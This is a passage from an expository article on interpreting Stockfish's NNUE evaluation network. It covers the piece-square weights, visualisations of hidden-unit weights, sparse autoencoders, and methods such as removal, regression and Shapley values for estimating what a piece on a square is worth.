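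Training normally starts from random numbers. For the piece-square output, the programmers instead copied in piece values from Stockfish's classical evaluation, in the engine's internal units:

| Piece | Starting value | Relative to a pawn |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 126 | 1.0 |
| Knight | 781 | 6.2 |
| Bishop | 825 | 6.5 |
| Rook | 1,276 | 10.1 |
| Queen | 2,538 | 20.1 |

Each value is the same on all 64 squares, in all 32 king buckets and for all eight ranges of piece count. The opponent's pieces get the same values with a minus sign, and the kings get 0.

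The ratios may look odd to readers used to counting a knight as about three pawns. The classical code had separate terms for pawn structure and passed pawns, so the basic value was only part of what a pawn could contribute. It also gave pawns a higher value in the endgame. *PSQT (Piece-Square Tables)* lists the values from another version of the classical code, in which a pawn was worth 188 in the middlegame and 248 in the endgame, against 753 and 832 for a knight. If trained networks value a pawn at closer to a third of a knight, they learned that from the data.

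Agreement with the starting values is much weaker evidence of what the network learned. If a rook is worth about one and a half bishops in the trained table, that doesn't show that training discovered the ratio, because the programmers set it at the start. But if a knight has a higher value on f3 than on a1, training must have produced the difference, since both entries started at 781. Training must also have produced any difference between two king positions or between the opening and the endgame.

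The averages could also stay near their starting values because training corrects the total score, and the later layers can make up for a piece value that is too high or too low. Training a second network from zeros, or from deliberately wrong values, and comparing its tables with the first network's could measure the influence of the starting values. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

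Entries for rare positions are easier to recognise here than among the hidden-unit weights, where they keep traces of their random initial values. If a king bucket hardly ever occurred in training, its entry for a knight on a given square should be close to the knight's initial value of 781 plus what the shared part learned for that square. If a rare bucket's table closely matches the average of the others, training probably added nothing specific to that bucket.

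The kings' tables started at 0, so they were learned entirely from the data. They are still hard to interpret, because a king move also changes the bucket, which replaces one of the two entries for every other piece. The king's own entry is therefore only part of the move's value, and some of it can be shifted to other king entries without changing any score, as with the hidden units.

### Reading a trained table

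Anyone can download a Stockfish network and look at these values. According to Stockfish's documentation, the training program can convert a published file back into its own format if the user specifies the network's feature set.

The next step is to choose the king squares and the piece count. With White's king on g1 and Black's on g8, both perspectives use bucket 29. In HalfKAv2_hm numbering, the "my knight" features in that bucket are 20,544 to 20,607, one for each square, and the "their knight" features are 20,608 to 20,671. Each feature's row of weights ends with eight piece-square values, the last of which applies to positions with 29 to 32 pieces. The value of a white knight on f3 is this last value for feature 20,565 ("my knight f3") minus the one for feature 20,653 ("their knight f6"), divided by two. Repeating the calculation for every square gives a table of 64 numbers that looks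 just like a hand-written piece-square table.

The training program stores the values divided by a constant, so they must be multiplied by that constant before they can be compared with 781. The pawn entries for the first and last ranks can be used to check the scale. A pawn can never stand on those ranks, so these entries are never used in an evaluation. If the training program changes only weights that are used, they should still be 126 after multiplication.

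A trained table can be compared with a classical one. *PSQT (Piece-Square Tables)* lists a version in which a knight's middlegame bonus was −96 on g1, 0 on f3, +71 on d6 and −195 on a8. The gap of 266 units between d6 and a8 is about a third of the knight's basic value. If a trained table also had low values in the corners and higher ones in the centre, the network would have learned something that chess players already believed and stored it where they could read it. If the table were nearly flat, the knight's position could still affect the evaluation through the later layers.

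The piece-square weights are unlikely to match a classical table exactly. The classical table used the same values for every king position and treated the left and right sides of the board alike. It was also used alongside separate terms such as mobility, which rewarded a knight for having many moves. The piece-square output has no separate mobility term, so its entries for central squares might include some of that reward.

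Nobody appears to have published an analysis of the trained values, for Stockfish or for another engine with a similar output. The training code contains the starting values, and the engine prints the output's total for any position, but it seems to be unknown whether the values in the trained knight table rise towards the centre and how much they change when the king castles. These questions should be among the easiest in the field to answer, since the files are public and the calculation is two lookups and a subtraction.

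### What the later layers add or take away

Even a complete set of these tables would not show how much a piece contributes to the evaluation, because every feature also has weights to the hidden units. A knight on f3 might be worth 780 in the piece-square part, while its effect through the later layers is +60 in one position and −150 in another, for totals of 840 and 630. Only the total affects the training error, so adding 20 to the table and subtracting 20 from the later layers' contribution could leave the scores roughly the same.

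Stockfish can print the two parts separately. The `eval` command, which displays the static evaluation of a position, has done so since a change that Sobczyk (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957*, illustrated with a complicated middlegame. Both sides have a queen, two rooks, two bishops and a knight, and Black has six pawns to White's five. With Black to move, the command printed a line for each range of piece counts, including these four:

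| Pieces on the board | Piece-square part | Later layers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | +0.32 | −1.46 | −1.13 |
| 21–24 | +0.40 | −2.00 | −1.60 |
| 25–28 (used) | +0.57 | −2.12 | −1.54 |
| 29–32 | +3.38 | −2.00 | +1.37 |

The numbers are in pawns and from Black's point of view, and some totals are off by 0.01 because of rounding. There are 25 pieces on the board, so the engine uses the third line. The piece-square part gives Black an advantage of 0.57, which fits the extra pawn. The later layers subtract 2.12, so the network's full evaluation puts White ahead by 1.54. Like the piece-square part, the classical evaluation that Stockfish still had at the time favored Black, by 1.00.

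The last line shows what can happen when a table is used outside its range. Its piece-square part is +3.38, six times the figure the engine used for the same position. That table's weights apply only when at most three pieces have left the board, so they were rarely trained on positions like this one, with White's queen on d8 and a black pawn on h4. An odd value in one of the eight tables may therefore be for a situation where the engine would never use it.

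In the starting position, by contrast, the piece-square part is 0.00 in all eight lines of the example in Stockfish's *UCI & Commands*, as the symmetry requires. The whole score of +0.10 for White comes from the later layers.

The command labels the piece-square part "Material" and the other part "Positional", but these labels are only roughly accurate. The piece-square part can reward a knight for standing on a good square or penalise a pawn for leaving the king, which are positional matters. The later layers also have to account for some material value. Chess players generally consider two bishops together to be worth more than twice one bishop, but a table that adds up pieces one at a time can't include a bonus for the pair.

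The printed values, in pawns, are also in different units from the weights. According to Stockfish's guide to the evaluation, an advantage of 1.0 in recent versions means a 50% chance of winning, and the conversion depends on the position. A printed piece-square part of 1.00 therefore doesn't correspond to 126 internal units or any other fixed number. The command also prints a value for each piece, which it calculates by removing the piece and evaluating the position again, so this value includes the effects of both parts.

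In a fortress, the weaker side sets up a defence that the stronger side can't break, so the game is a draw despite a large difference in material. The table's sum over single pieces will usually favour the side with more material, so the later layers have to cancel nearly all of that advantage to reach the right score, and they don't always manage it. Between versions 16.1 and 18, Stockfish used a second, smaller network when the difference in material was large. anematode (2026) removed that network in *Dev Builds » 20260504-0632*, partly because its evaluations were poorer. The commit links to a test game in which the engine seemed to misjudge a fortress because every position went to the small network.

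One version of Stockfish's evaluation code uses the gap between the two parts to measure how complicated a position is, and reduces the score accordingly. A gap of 900 internal units takes 5% off the network's score. The difference between the parts is therefore useful to the engine, although we can't tell from this which chess concepts belong to either.

### The printed split in Stockfish 19

Stockfish's 2026 code for the `eval` command still prints both columns. This code dates from before May, when the engine had two networks, and always shows the larger network's values. In a position with a big difference in material, the printed split could therefore describe a network that the search was not using.

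The piece-square features survived a later major reorganisation of the code. A clean-up by zungur (2026), in *Dev Builds » 20260614-0758*, kept HalfKAv2_hm in use under the name PSQFeatureSet after the programmers had merged its accumulator with the one for threat inputs. This is only indirect evidence that the features' eight direct weights survived too. Stockfish's announcement of version 19 mentions no change to the piece-square output or to `eval`, so both have probably survived. Running `eval` in version 19 would show whether the two columns are still there.

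## Pictures of the hidden-unit weights

The weights of the piece-square output can be looked up one at a time, but the hidden units have too many for that. The 2025 network has 3,072 units per perspective, 11 kinds of piece and 32 king buckets, so its first layer contains 3,072 × 11 × 32 = 1,081,344 tables of 64 squares each. Programmers have therefore drawn such tables as coloured boards, where patterns might be easier to see. The idea is older than NNUE, and its best-known success was in backgammon.

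### Two detectors in a backgammon network

In the late 1980s, Tesauro and Sejnowski trained backgammon networks on moves that Tesauro, a strong player, had scored by hand. *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon* includes a drawing of the weights of one version, which had 651 inputs and no hidden units. Its inputs fed the output directly, as in an NNUE's piece-square output, so a positive weight always raised the score of a move. The drawing had clear vertical stripes, which meant that the network treated a certain number of men on a point, or a certain change in that number, as good or bad almost anywhere on the board.

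Networks this easy to read played worse than the best ones. One without hidden units won about 50% of its games against Gammontool, a program from Sun Microsystems, while the best network with hidden units won 59%. Tesauro and Sejnowski called the analysis of trained weights "an exceedingly difficult problem" and learned much of what they knew about their networks by playing against them.

They did trace one bad habit to the inputs. A network kept piling men onto points it already held, because a single input covered both making a new point and changing the number of men on an existing one. Making a point is often valuable, so the input had acquired a large positive weight, which also rewarded the piling up. The habit disappeared when they gave the two cases separate inputs, so the change in play, as well as the weights, supported their explanation.

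A few years later, in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, Tesauro trained networks by having them play against themselves, with only a plain description of the board as input. Those with hidden units had 10 to 40. Tesauro drew the input weights of two hidden units from the best network, using white squares for positive weights, black squares for negative ones, and larger squares for larger weights.

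He described one unit as apparently a detector for races, in which both players just hurry their men home. Its weights for Black's men were negative and grew in equal steps along the board. It also had a positive weight for men Black had taken off and a negative weight for men White had taken off. A race depends on how far each player's men still have to travel, so a penalty that grows in equal steps is close to the formula a backgammon player would write down.

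The other unit seemed to detect a Black attack. It had strong positive weights for points that Black held in his home board and for White men on the bar, where men wait after being hit. It also had positive weights for single White men, which Black can hit, and negative weights for points that White held in Black's home board. All of these affect whether an attack will succeed.

The interpretation of the race unit is the more convincing of the two, because the unit's weights match a known formula in detail. But Tesauro did not explain how he chose these two units, describe the others, or report how the network played without them. He observed that the networks favoured running and tactical play, which is consistent with both interpretations but does not test them. His networks were also far easier to examine than an NNUE, since a person could look at all 40 units in an afternoon.

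### How the drawing tools work

The first tool for looking at Stockfish's network appeared before the engine officially adopted the network. It was an NNUE page in the programmer hxim's online guide to Stockfish's evaluation, which the Chessprogramming wiki links to. A forum post of 4 August 2020 announced the page as a way to look inside the network and see its estimates for each square.

*Analyze Stockfish NNUE weights* (ddobbelaere, 2020), published that December, contains a short script that draws all 256 hidden units of an early network in one image. The script reads the biases and the 41,024 × 256 first-layer weights from the network file and gives each unit its own panel. The left half of the panel is for the player's own pieces and the right half for the opponent's, with pawns at the top, followed by knights, bishops, rooks and queens.

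Every weight depends on two squares, so the script draws each kind of piece as a large board made of smaller ones. The knight's large board, for example, has one block for each square where the knight can stand, and each block is a miniature board with one cell for each square of the player's king. The weight for "my king on g1, my knight on f3" is the g1 cell inside the f3 block. Each kind of piece has 64 blocks of 64 cells, or 4,096 cells in total, except pawns, which have only 48 blocks because they never stand on the first or last rank. The complete image has nearly ten million cells.

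The script colours each cell by the size of the weight, ignoring its sign. It also marks some units as "dead features", meaning that all their weights are close to zero. The cut-off is 10, on a scale where a hidden unit's upper limit is 127. However, the script reverses the signs of the weights before this check, so it only tests that no original weight is below −10. It would therefore also label a unit dead if all its large weights were positive.

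Stockfish's training program later included a more flexible visualiser. The instructions in *nnue-pytorch* give one command for drawing a network and another for drawing the difference between two. The visualiser first adds the shared and king-specific parts of each weight, so the picture shows the weights the engine uses. It leaves out the piece-square output.

Users can choose between two layouts. The default is piece-centred, like ddobbelaere's, and makes it easy to see how the weight for a knight on f3, for example, varies with the king's position. The king-centred layout swaps the two levels, so each king square has a large block containing a miniature board of piece squares. Each block is then a piece-square table for one king position, which is more natural for a chess player.

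The visualiser can also sort the units by the sum of the absolute values of their weights. If the user supplies a second network as a reference, the program subtracts its weights before sorting, so the units that differ most come first. This subtraction makes sense for two stages of the same training run, but for two networks trained separately it would compare unrelated units, because units are numbered arbitrarily.

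A modern network with 3,072 units needs about 145 million cells, because each unit's panel is 128 cells wide and 368 high. At the default picture size, more than a hundred cells would share each pixel, so individual weights would be visible only after zooming in. Pointing at a cell shows its unit, piece, piece square and king square.

*Visualization of a NNUE*, posted by Shawn in August 2024, has pictures that are much easier to take in. They show a network with 1,024 hidden units, with one 64-square board for each unit. In the first picture, the colour of a square represents the weight from a white bishop on that square to the unit. Further pictures do the same for pawns, knights, rooks and queens. Each square has only one weight, so the boards leave out any dependence on the king's position, which takes up most of the space in Stockfish's pictures.

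### What people have seen

The thread contains five sets of 1,024 boards, but neither Shawn nor the people who replied described the patterns on any of them.

When Shawn was asked whether the program could also draw a particular position, he said it once could, but he had removed the option "due to underwhelming results". He restored it to show two pictures of Kiwipete, a crowded middlegame position that programmers use to test whether an engine generates legal moves correctly. Srdja Matovic, another participant, took the remark to mean that Shawn had found no patterns related to the position, but Shawn didn't confirm this. The results were probably underwhelming partly because such a picture has only one relevant weight for each occupied square. Neighbouring squares usually hold different pieces, so any smooth region on the bishop board would break up into unrelated dots.

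Shawn also posted a picture of a weak network from a training program he was still writing, again without describing how it differed from the strong one. The thread doesn't establish whether the weak network's boards were just as orderly, which would make order a poor sign of chess knowledge, or looked like random noise, which would suggest that training had at least something to do with the patterns.

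The clearest findings from pictures of NNUE weights concern faults in training. In *Detect vanishing gradients*, ddobbelaere mentions a training run whose network had dead weights for some king positions. Such a fault is easier to see in a large image, where whole regions are blank, than in a list of ten million numbers. Developers of the training program also drew the outputs of hidden units and discovered that many units in their early networks were dead. Partly in response, they changed the settings of the optimiser, the part of the program that adjusts the weights.

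Even a picture of the difference between two stages of training can mislead. ddobbelaere points out that a weight that receives no information from the training data can still change, and so not be blank in the picture, if training uses gradient centralisation. This technique subtracts the average adjustment across a layer's units from each unit's own. Suppose that, without it, the adjustments to the same weight in four units would be 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2. The average is 0.2, so the actual adjustments are −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0. So the first unit's weight changes without any information from the data, while the second and fourth units' weights stay the same despite receiving some. He suggests continuing the training for a while without the technique and then comparing the networks.

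A visible pattern can also have a technical cause. Klamath233 suspected that the training data had made Pikafish's weights asymmetrical, but a respondent pointed instead to the code, which doesn't mirror the board when the king is on the middle file.

This explains why the weights can differ, but not why they do. The cause could be uneven training data or the random initial weights. One hidden unit might respond to attacks on the left and another to attacks on the right. Each unit's board would then be lopsided, but mirrored positions could still get nearly the same score, so lopsided weights don't mean that the engine's evaluation is biased toward one side of the board.

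Readers of Stockfish's pictures can make the opposite mistake and take symmetry for something the network has learned. HalfKAv2_hm mirrors the board, so the visualiser draws each weight in two places. This makes the map for each kind of piece perfectly symmetrical from left to right, even if the network has learned nothing.

### How a picture can mislead

The choice of colours can create or remove a pattern. If a program gives each board its own colour scale, a unit with weights between −0.02 and 0.02 looks as vivid as one with weights between −1 and 1. Shawn later posted the bishop boards with a common scale, using red for negative weights, white for zero and blue for positive, so that readers can compare them. On a common scale, however, a few very large weights can make all the others look pale. The Stockfish visualiser's default range, from −1 to 1, avoids this by giving weights outside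 the range the colour of the nearest limit. But on ddobbelaere's scale, which stops at 64, a weight of 120 looks the same as one of 64.

Shawn made another version in which he reversed the colours of units with a negative outgoing weight for the player to move. Blue then means that a bishop on the square tends to help that player through its effect on this unit. In a network with one hidden layer, this removes much of the ambiguity about whether a high value is good or bad. The same method can't be used for Stockfish, because each value the first layer passes on has hundreds of outgoing weights, some positive and some negative.

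Viewers may also see patterns in noise. Matovic joked in Shawn's thread that the pictures might help a fellow member with his "apophenia", the tendency to find meaningful patterns in random data. If a template such as "high in the centre, low at the edge" were compared with 1,024 boards whose 64 squares contain independent random numbers, the correlation would average zero, but the best match would typically have a correlation of about 0.4. With five kinds of piece and 20 templates, or about 100,000 comparisons, the best match would reach about 0.5.

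Real weights are harder to judge because neighbouring squares may have similar values. If each board effectively had 16 independent patches instead of 64 independent squares, the best of 1,024 matches with a single template would typically reach 0.7. A person who scrolls through the boards and stops at a beautiful one is also picking the best of many, usually without counting the boards passed over. Sorting by total weight is more objective, but a unit can have large input weights and little influence on the score.

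Smoothness alone is also weak evidence. *Visualizing Weights* reports smooth shapes, resembling pictures of electron orbitals, that appeared when the researchers multiplied weights across several layers of image networks. The shapes were typical, but the researchers didn't know how to interpret them. The paper also reports horizontal bands throughout the last few layers of networks that end by averaging over the whole image. These bands reflect the network's design more than any particular object in the images.

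The way pieces move can produce striking patterns in these pictures. For example, a unit's bishop board might have a bright diagonal from a2 to f7, the weak point next to Black's uncastled king. These are squares from which a bishop could attack f7 if nothing stood in the way. A chess player would probably say that the unit detects an attack on f7, but the weight for a bishop on c4 is the same when a pawn on d5 blocks the diagonal. One would need to examine the unit's pawn weights to find out whether it also responds to the blocking pawn. Rook boards could have bright files and ranks for similar reasons.

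Where pieces usually stand also affects how the boards look. Knights are often on f3 and c3 and seldom on a8, so training adjusts the weights for f3 and c3 far more often. The common squares could stand out on a board simply because their weights have moved further from their starting values. Similarly, a pawn board might show little variation on the first and last ranks because no pawn was ever there, rather than because the network learned something about pawns.

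### Controls for visual reading

Several comparisons could separate chess knowledge from these other causes, but nobody appears to have published any of them for an NNUE. Shawn's weak network is the closest thing to such a comparison.

The simplest control is to draw the weights of an untrained network of the same design. These are random, so the boards would look like static, and almost any trained network would look more meaningful. Shuffling the 64 weights on each trained board has the same weakness, because it destroys the smoothness along with every other spatial pattern. A fairer test would keep the smoothness, for instance by turning boards upside down or labeling knight boards "bishop". If chess players found the altered boards just as meaningful, there would be little reason to trust their readings of the originals.

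One could also train a network on real positions after shuffling the scores among them. The pieces would stand on their usual squares, but the scores would no longer indicate which positions were good. Any pattern that still appeared in this network would have to come from how often pieces occupy each square, the design of the network or the training method.

A unit that resembles an intact pawn shield in one network might be an accident of that training run. It is more likely to reflect something useful for predicting scores if five runs with different random starts all produce such a unit. Checking this would require first matching units across the runs, for example by finding pairs whose outputs rise and fall together over a large set of positions.

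Blind raters would guard against people seeing the patterns they hope to find. The easiest test is to show strong players unlabelled boards and ask which of five pieces each board belongs to. Guessing would be right about one time in five. Doing reliably better would show that the boards contain information specific to each piece, though perhaps only about how it moves.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) applies a more demanding test to language models. It sampled 100 hidden units at random rather than picking the clearest examples. For each unit, a language model read the passages of text that activated it most strongly and wrote a description. Using only this description, the model then sorted 20 new passages, ten that activated the unit and ten that didn't. It was right 87% of the time for a network designed to have few active units, 61% for an ordinary network with the same prediction error,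 and 57% for a minimal ordinary network. Guessing would give 50%.

The test would be easy to adapt to chess. One player would look at a unit's boards and write a description such as "active when White's kingside pawns are at home", and another would use it to sort 20 positions. Success is not certain, because ordinary language models scored low, but an NNUE has the advantage that its inputs already have names.

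### Attempts to decode whole networks

In *Neural nets, nodes to features?*, Corbit (2023) asked whether anyone had turned a trained network back into features and scores. Graham Laight answered that in his brief experiments the conversion became prohibitively difficult above about ten hidden units, although he expected a serious attempt to get further. Another programmer said it could be done, but he had estimated piece values from engines' scores without decoding any hidden units.

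Researchers who study other networks now often use sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list of values inside a network, x, as a sum of components:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + b

Each d is a fixed direction that the autoencoder learns, and b is a constant. Training pushes most of the f's to zero in any one position. Researchers hope that each component corresponds to one concept, even where single hidden units mix several.

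*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning* (2024) applied the method to language-model-style networks for chess and Othello. The chess network learned from 16 million human games written as text and predicted a legal move 99.8% of the time. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* reports that autoencoders trained on the real networks did substantially better than those trained on networks with random weights, a control that the NNUE pictures lack. The Othello network's hidden units did quite well even without an autoencoder, which suggests that some of them directly represented parts of the board.

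*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) compared pairs of continuations from a game to find components related to a chess program's plans. Its interpretation was mostly qualitative, but the researchers also checked for spurious correlations. Zhang (2026) tried to predict each component of a network for 6×6 Othello from simple yes/no statements about the game. In the first layer, 58.1% of the components of one type could be predicted almost perfectly.

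No comparable study of an NNUE appears to exist, although the network's first layer would make a sparse autoencoder's components unusually easy to draw. If the autoencoder were trained on the accumulator's totals before clipping, each piece would add a fixed amount to the value used to calculate a component's activity, so the component could be drawn as a set of boards, just like a hidden unit.

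## Measuring what a piece on a square is worth

We can also estimate how much a knight on f3 matters to a network by using its score instead of its weights. The score combines the effects of every hidden unit, so we don't have to interpret each one. The hard part is deriving a value for one piece from a score for the whole position. People have tried taking the piece off the board, fitting a table to many scores, averaging over combinations of pieces, and training a second network to predict the value.

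### Taking a piece off the board

Stockfish's `eval` command prints a board with a value under each piece. According to Stockfish's 2026 source code, the program gets these values by removing one piece at a time and evaluating again:

value of the piece = score with the piece − score without it.

Both scores are from White's point of view, so a black piece that helps Black has a negative value. The program does this for every piece except the kings. It doesn't search, so the values describe the network alone.

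Sobczyk printed such a board for the complicated middlegame discussed earlier, in which the network puts White ahead by 1.54 pawns:

| Piece | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | +12.4 (d8) | −5.04 (g6) |
| Rooks | +6.03 (g2), +4.81 (b1) | −4.02 (h5), −3.89 (b7) |
| Bishops | +4.79 (e3), +4.54 (e2) | −3.32 (g7), −1.62 (e8) |
| Knight | +3.71 (b6) | −4.82 (d6) |
| Pawns | from +0.50 (g5) to +2.33 (e4) | from −1.81 (a6) to +1.17 (h4) |

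White's queen is worth more than twice as much as Black's. If the network were a piece-square table, these values would, apart from the kings' entries, add up to its score. Instead, they add up to +16.19, more than ten times the score.

Removal can overcount a piece's contribution. In the pawn-shield unit described earlier, losing any one of the three pawns cuts the output from 0.5 to 0, so removal credits each pawn with the full 0.5, or 1.5 in total. Removal can also undercount. If either of two pieces is enough to guard a square, removing just one changes nothing, so both get zero credit.

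A small change to the code would split each removal value into a piece-square part and a part from the later layers. The piece-square part would be half the difference between two table entries, as long as the removal kept the position in the same piece-count range. Sobczyk's position has 25 pieces, so every removal switches to the weights for 21 to 24 pieces. The effect is probably small here, because the two sets of weights give the full position scores only 0.06 apart. The later-layer part would show the combined effect of the knight's thousands of hidden-unit weights in this position, but not the effect of any single weight.

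Two black pawns in the example have positive values, as if Black would be better off without them. The pawn on h4 has a value of +1.17 because it stands between Black's rook on h5 and White's king on h1. Removing it leaves White in check with Black to move, which is illegal, but the program doesn't exclude illegal positions, and the network scores this one like any other. There is no similar explanation for the pawn on e5, which has a value of +0.12.

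Users have found similar oddities in ordinary openings. In *piece values NNUE of Stockfish 15.1*, PrettyHardy describes modifying the engine to send these values to other chess programs, hoping to use them as a free coach. In the starting position, White's pawn on h2 was worth −0.17. Someone explained to him that losing it would open the h-file for an attack. But few positions with only that pawn missing and every other piece on its starting square can have appeared in the network's training data, because a black knight would have had to capture the pawn and then return.

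Ilampozhil25, replying in the same thread, noticed that Black's e-pawn had a positive value in both the Italian Game and the Ruy Lopez, two of the most common openings. Nobody in the thread explained why. One possible reason is that players who are missing a pawn this early have often sacrificed it for compensation, such as faster development. A network trained on such games could learn to evaluate positions with a missing pawn as if there were compensation, even when the pawn has just been removed from the board.

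PrettyHardy also compared White's bishop in the two openings. It was worth +3.00 on c4 in the Italian and +2.76 on b5 in the Ruy Lopez, and he asked whether the network therefore rated the Italian higher. It did, at least without search, scoring the Italian 0.63 and the Ruy Lopez 0.40. Removing the bishop leaves the same position in both cases, so the 0.24 difference in the bishop's value matches the difference between these scores, apart from rounding. Comparing one piece on two squares thus cancels out the artificial position without the bishop, which makes the comparison more trustworthy than either value alone. It is also closer to what a piece-square table shows.

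Removal values can also be measured with a searching engine. *The REAL value of chess pieces*, by the developer of the browser extension LiChess Tools, uses Stockfish 16.1 at a depth of 20 single moves. In the starting position, Black's a-pawn had almost no value, and the e-pawn was White's least valuable. In one puzzle, a pawn correctly had a negative value because the position was a draw without it, but White had an advantage of 10 with it. The value of the bishop next to it was meaningless because removing the bishop made the position invalid. Search can work out the tactical consequences of removing a piece, but the resulting position is still just as unnatural.

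### Fitting a table to many scores

In the thread where Corbit asked about turning networks back into features, Christopher Whittington suggested a method that doesn't alter the positions. He wrote that anyone with 100 million positions and Stockfish 15's depth-7 scores for them could use linear regression to recover the engine's "virtual" piece values or piece-square tables. He had done this for piece values, in eight phases of the game, for as many NNUE engines as he could get.

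For a full table, the equation is

score ≈ c + T(knight, f3) × n(knight, f3) + T(knight, g1) × n(knight, g1) + …

with one term for every kind of piece on every square. Each n comes from the position. It is 1 if White has that piece on the square, −1 if Black has it on the corresponding square from Black's side, and 0 if neither or both do. The T's are the unknown table entries, and c is a constant. Regression chooses the values that make the squared errors, added up over all positions, as small as possible. Without the kings there are 304 entries: 64 each for knights, bishops, rooks and queens, and 48 for pawns. With 100 million positions there would be enough data for a separate table for each king bucket.

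Each entry is an average. Suppose a knight on f3 adds 60 centipawns in 80% of the positions where it appears and subtracts 20 in the rest. If the other entries account for everything else, the fitted value is

0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × (−20) = 44,

which isn't the knight's value in any of the positions. If half the positions were of each kind, the entry would be 20. The network would be the same, but its "virtual" table would have changed with the choice of positions.

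That choice can even reverse the familiar rule that knights are weak on the edge of the board. 3dkingdoms' *Automatic Tuning & Learning for Slow Chess Blitz Classic* describes an automatically tuned evaluation that began to favor knights there. The programmer guessed that knights in the games mostly went to the edge when it helped, for instance in an attack on the king, so the data contained too few examples of bad knights on the edge.

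A fitted table would also combine the piece-square output with whatever part of the later layers' effect can be added up piece by piece. Stockfish can print the two parts separately, so one could fit a table to the later layers' part alone and see how much those layers typically add to the value of a knight on f3. Nobody in Corbit's thread reports trying this.

Whittington's scores came from a search, which weakens any link to the weights. A search score is essentially the static evaluation of a position several moves later, when the knight may have left f3 or been captured. Static scores would be a better target for studying the network.

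Whittington wanted to find out which engines had the same or similar training data. He plotted each piece's value against the phase of the game and compared the shapes of the graphs across engines. He didn't post the graphs or say how similar they were for engines known to be unrelated. Some similarity is inevitable, since every strong engine has to value a rook above a knight.

Other regressions use game results instead of engine scores, so they tell us more about chess than about any particular network. In *Finding the value of pieces* (2022), the Lichess user ubdip took 100,000 positions from games that an NNUE engine played against itself and predicted each result from the difference in material. A knight was worth 3.16 pawns, a bishop 3.28, a rook 4.93 and a queen 9.82. In the follow-up, *Comments on piece values*, ubdip repeated the regression with an engine that searched normally but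 evaluated positions at random. The values were compressed, with the queen at 5.09 and the knight at 1.83, but the pieces were still in the right order. Since that engine's evaluation contained no piece values, the order must have come from the rules of the game.

*Inferring Piece Value in Chess and Chess Variants* (Pav, 2025) applied a similar method to about four million human games and controlled for the players' ratings. A knight was worth 147 rating points when Pav used all the positions, but 195 without those where the next move was a capture. In the middle of an exchange, a player can be a knight ahead for just one move, which makes knights look less valuable. Pav also warns that such values are observational. Stronger players are less likely to fall behind in material, and ratings measure their strength imperfectly.

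### Sharing the score among the pieces

Shapley values, from game theory, deal with the double counting in removal values. They divide a total among contributors by crediting each with the average amount it adds, taken across every order in which the contributors could be added. *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) uses them to divide an engine's evaluation among the pieces. Pálsson and Björnsson had earlier divided Stockfish's evaluation among named concepts such as king safety.

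Spinnato's simplest example has white rooks on e3 and e4 against a black queen on c6, plus the kings. The engine gives White a 50% chance of winning. It also gives White 50% with only the kings on the board, so the contributions of the three pieces must add up to zero. There are six orders in which to put them back. The table shows how many percentage points each piece adds to White's chances when it arrives:

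| Order of arrival | Queen c6 | Rook e4 | Rook e3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen, e4, e3 | −48.3 | +26.0 | +22.3 |
| Queen, e3, e4 | −48.3 | +21.7 | +26.6 |
| e4, queen, e3 | −70.6 | +48.3 | +22.3 |
| e3, queen, e4 | −69.7 | +21.7 | +48.0 |
| e4, e3, queen | −49.7 | +48.3 | +1.4 |
| e3, e4, queen | −49.7 | +1.7 | +48.0 |
| Average | −56 | +28 | +28 |

The averages are the Shapley values. A rook added first is worth 48 points, because it turns a draw into a win. If the other rook is already there and the queen isn't, the added rook is worth less than 2 points, because White is already winning. Removing one piece at a time from the full position would give −49.7 for the queen and about +22 for each rook, which add up to −5.7 instead of zero.

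In the pawn-shield example, Shapley values would give each pawn a third of the 0.5, so they would add up to the right total. But they average over many more artificial positions than simple removal uses, and most of those positions are missing several pieces instead of one.

Spinnato used Stockfish 17.1 and gave it five seconds for the original position and a tenth of a second for each altered one. He converted its scores into winning chances so that forced mates wouldn't dominate the results. The kings always stayed on the board. If removing a piece made the position illegal, the program gave the move to the other player, and if the position was still illegal, it scored it as a draw. It evaluated at most 10,000 altered positions per board.

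Many of the results would make sense to a chess player. A black rook hemmed in by pawns contributed 0.32 to Black's chances, while White's more active rook contributed 0.56 to White's. In an open endgame, a bishop was worth 0.36 and the opposing knight 0.26. In a blocked position from a 2016 game, the knight was worth 0.40 and the bishop 0.27, a reversal that fixed piece values couldn't reproduce.

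These are chosen examples, however, and Spinnato did not test whether the values help players. He also notes that a Shapley value doesn't measure how the evaluation would change if the piece were removed from the actual position. The kings get no value, so the method can't identify the best move in one of his examples, which is a king move.

The same calculation can compare engines. In a position from a 2018 game between Stockfish and AlphaZero, Stockfish gave White a 91% chance and Leela 67%. Stockfish valued White's rook on f6 at 0.41 and Black's queen at 0.30, while Leela valued both at about 0.35. The engines differ in their search as well as their networks, and these figures don't show which difference caused the disagreement.

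Spinnato puts the practical limit at about 14 pieces besides the kings, for which the calculation takes around five minutes. Fourteen pieces have 2^14 = 16,384 combinations, and the 30 in the starting position have more than a billion. Most of the time goes to the search. At a million static evaluations a second, well below Stockfish's normal speed, evaluating all 16,384 combinations without search would take less than a fiftieth of a second. Shapley values for the network alone would therefore be quick to compute, and they would be more relevant to its weights than Spinnato's.

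### Networks that predict a piece's value

In *On the Value of Chess Squares*, Gupta, Maharaj and colleagues (2023) trained a small network whose input was only a piece's colour, type and square. Their data came from more than 2,000 grandmaster games. They scored each position with Stockfish 16 and used that score as the target for every piece in it. If White was ahead by 3, for example, the target was 3 for both White's best knight and an idle one in the corner. The network had two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 units, and was trained to minimise the squared error.

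Since the network's input contains nothing else on the board, its best possible output is the average score of all positions with that piece on that square. This average isn't the same as the piece's contribution to the score. A white pawn on h6 had one of the highest values for a pawn, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that advanced kingside pawns are especially dangerous. But White may often get a pawn to h6 because an attack is already succeeding, in which case the pawn's value includes the advantage from the whole attack.

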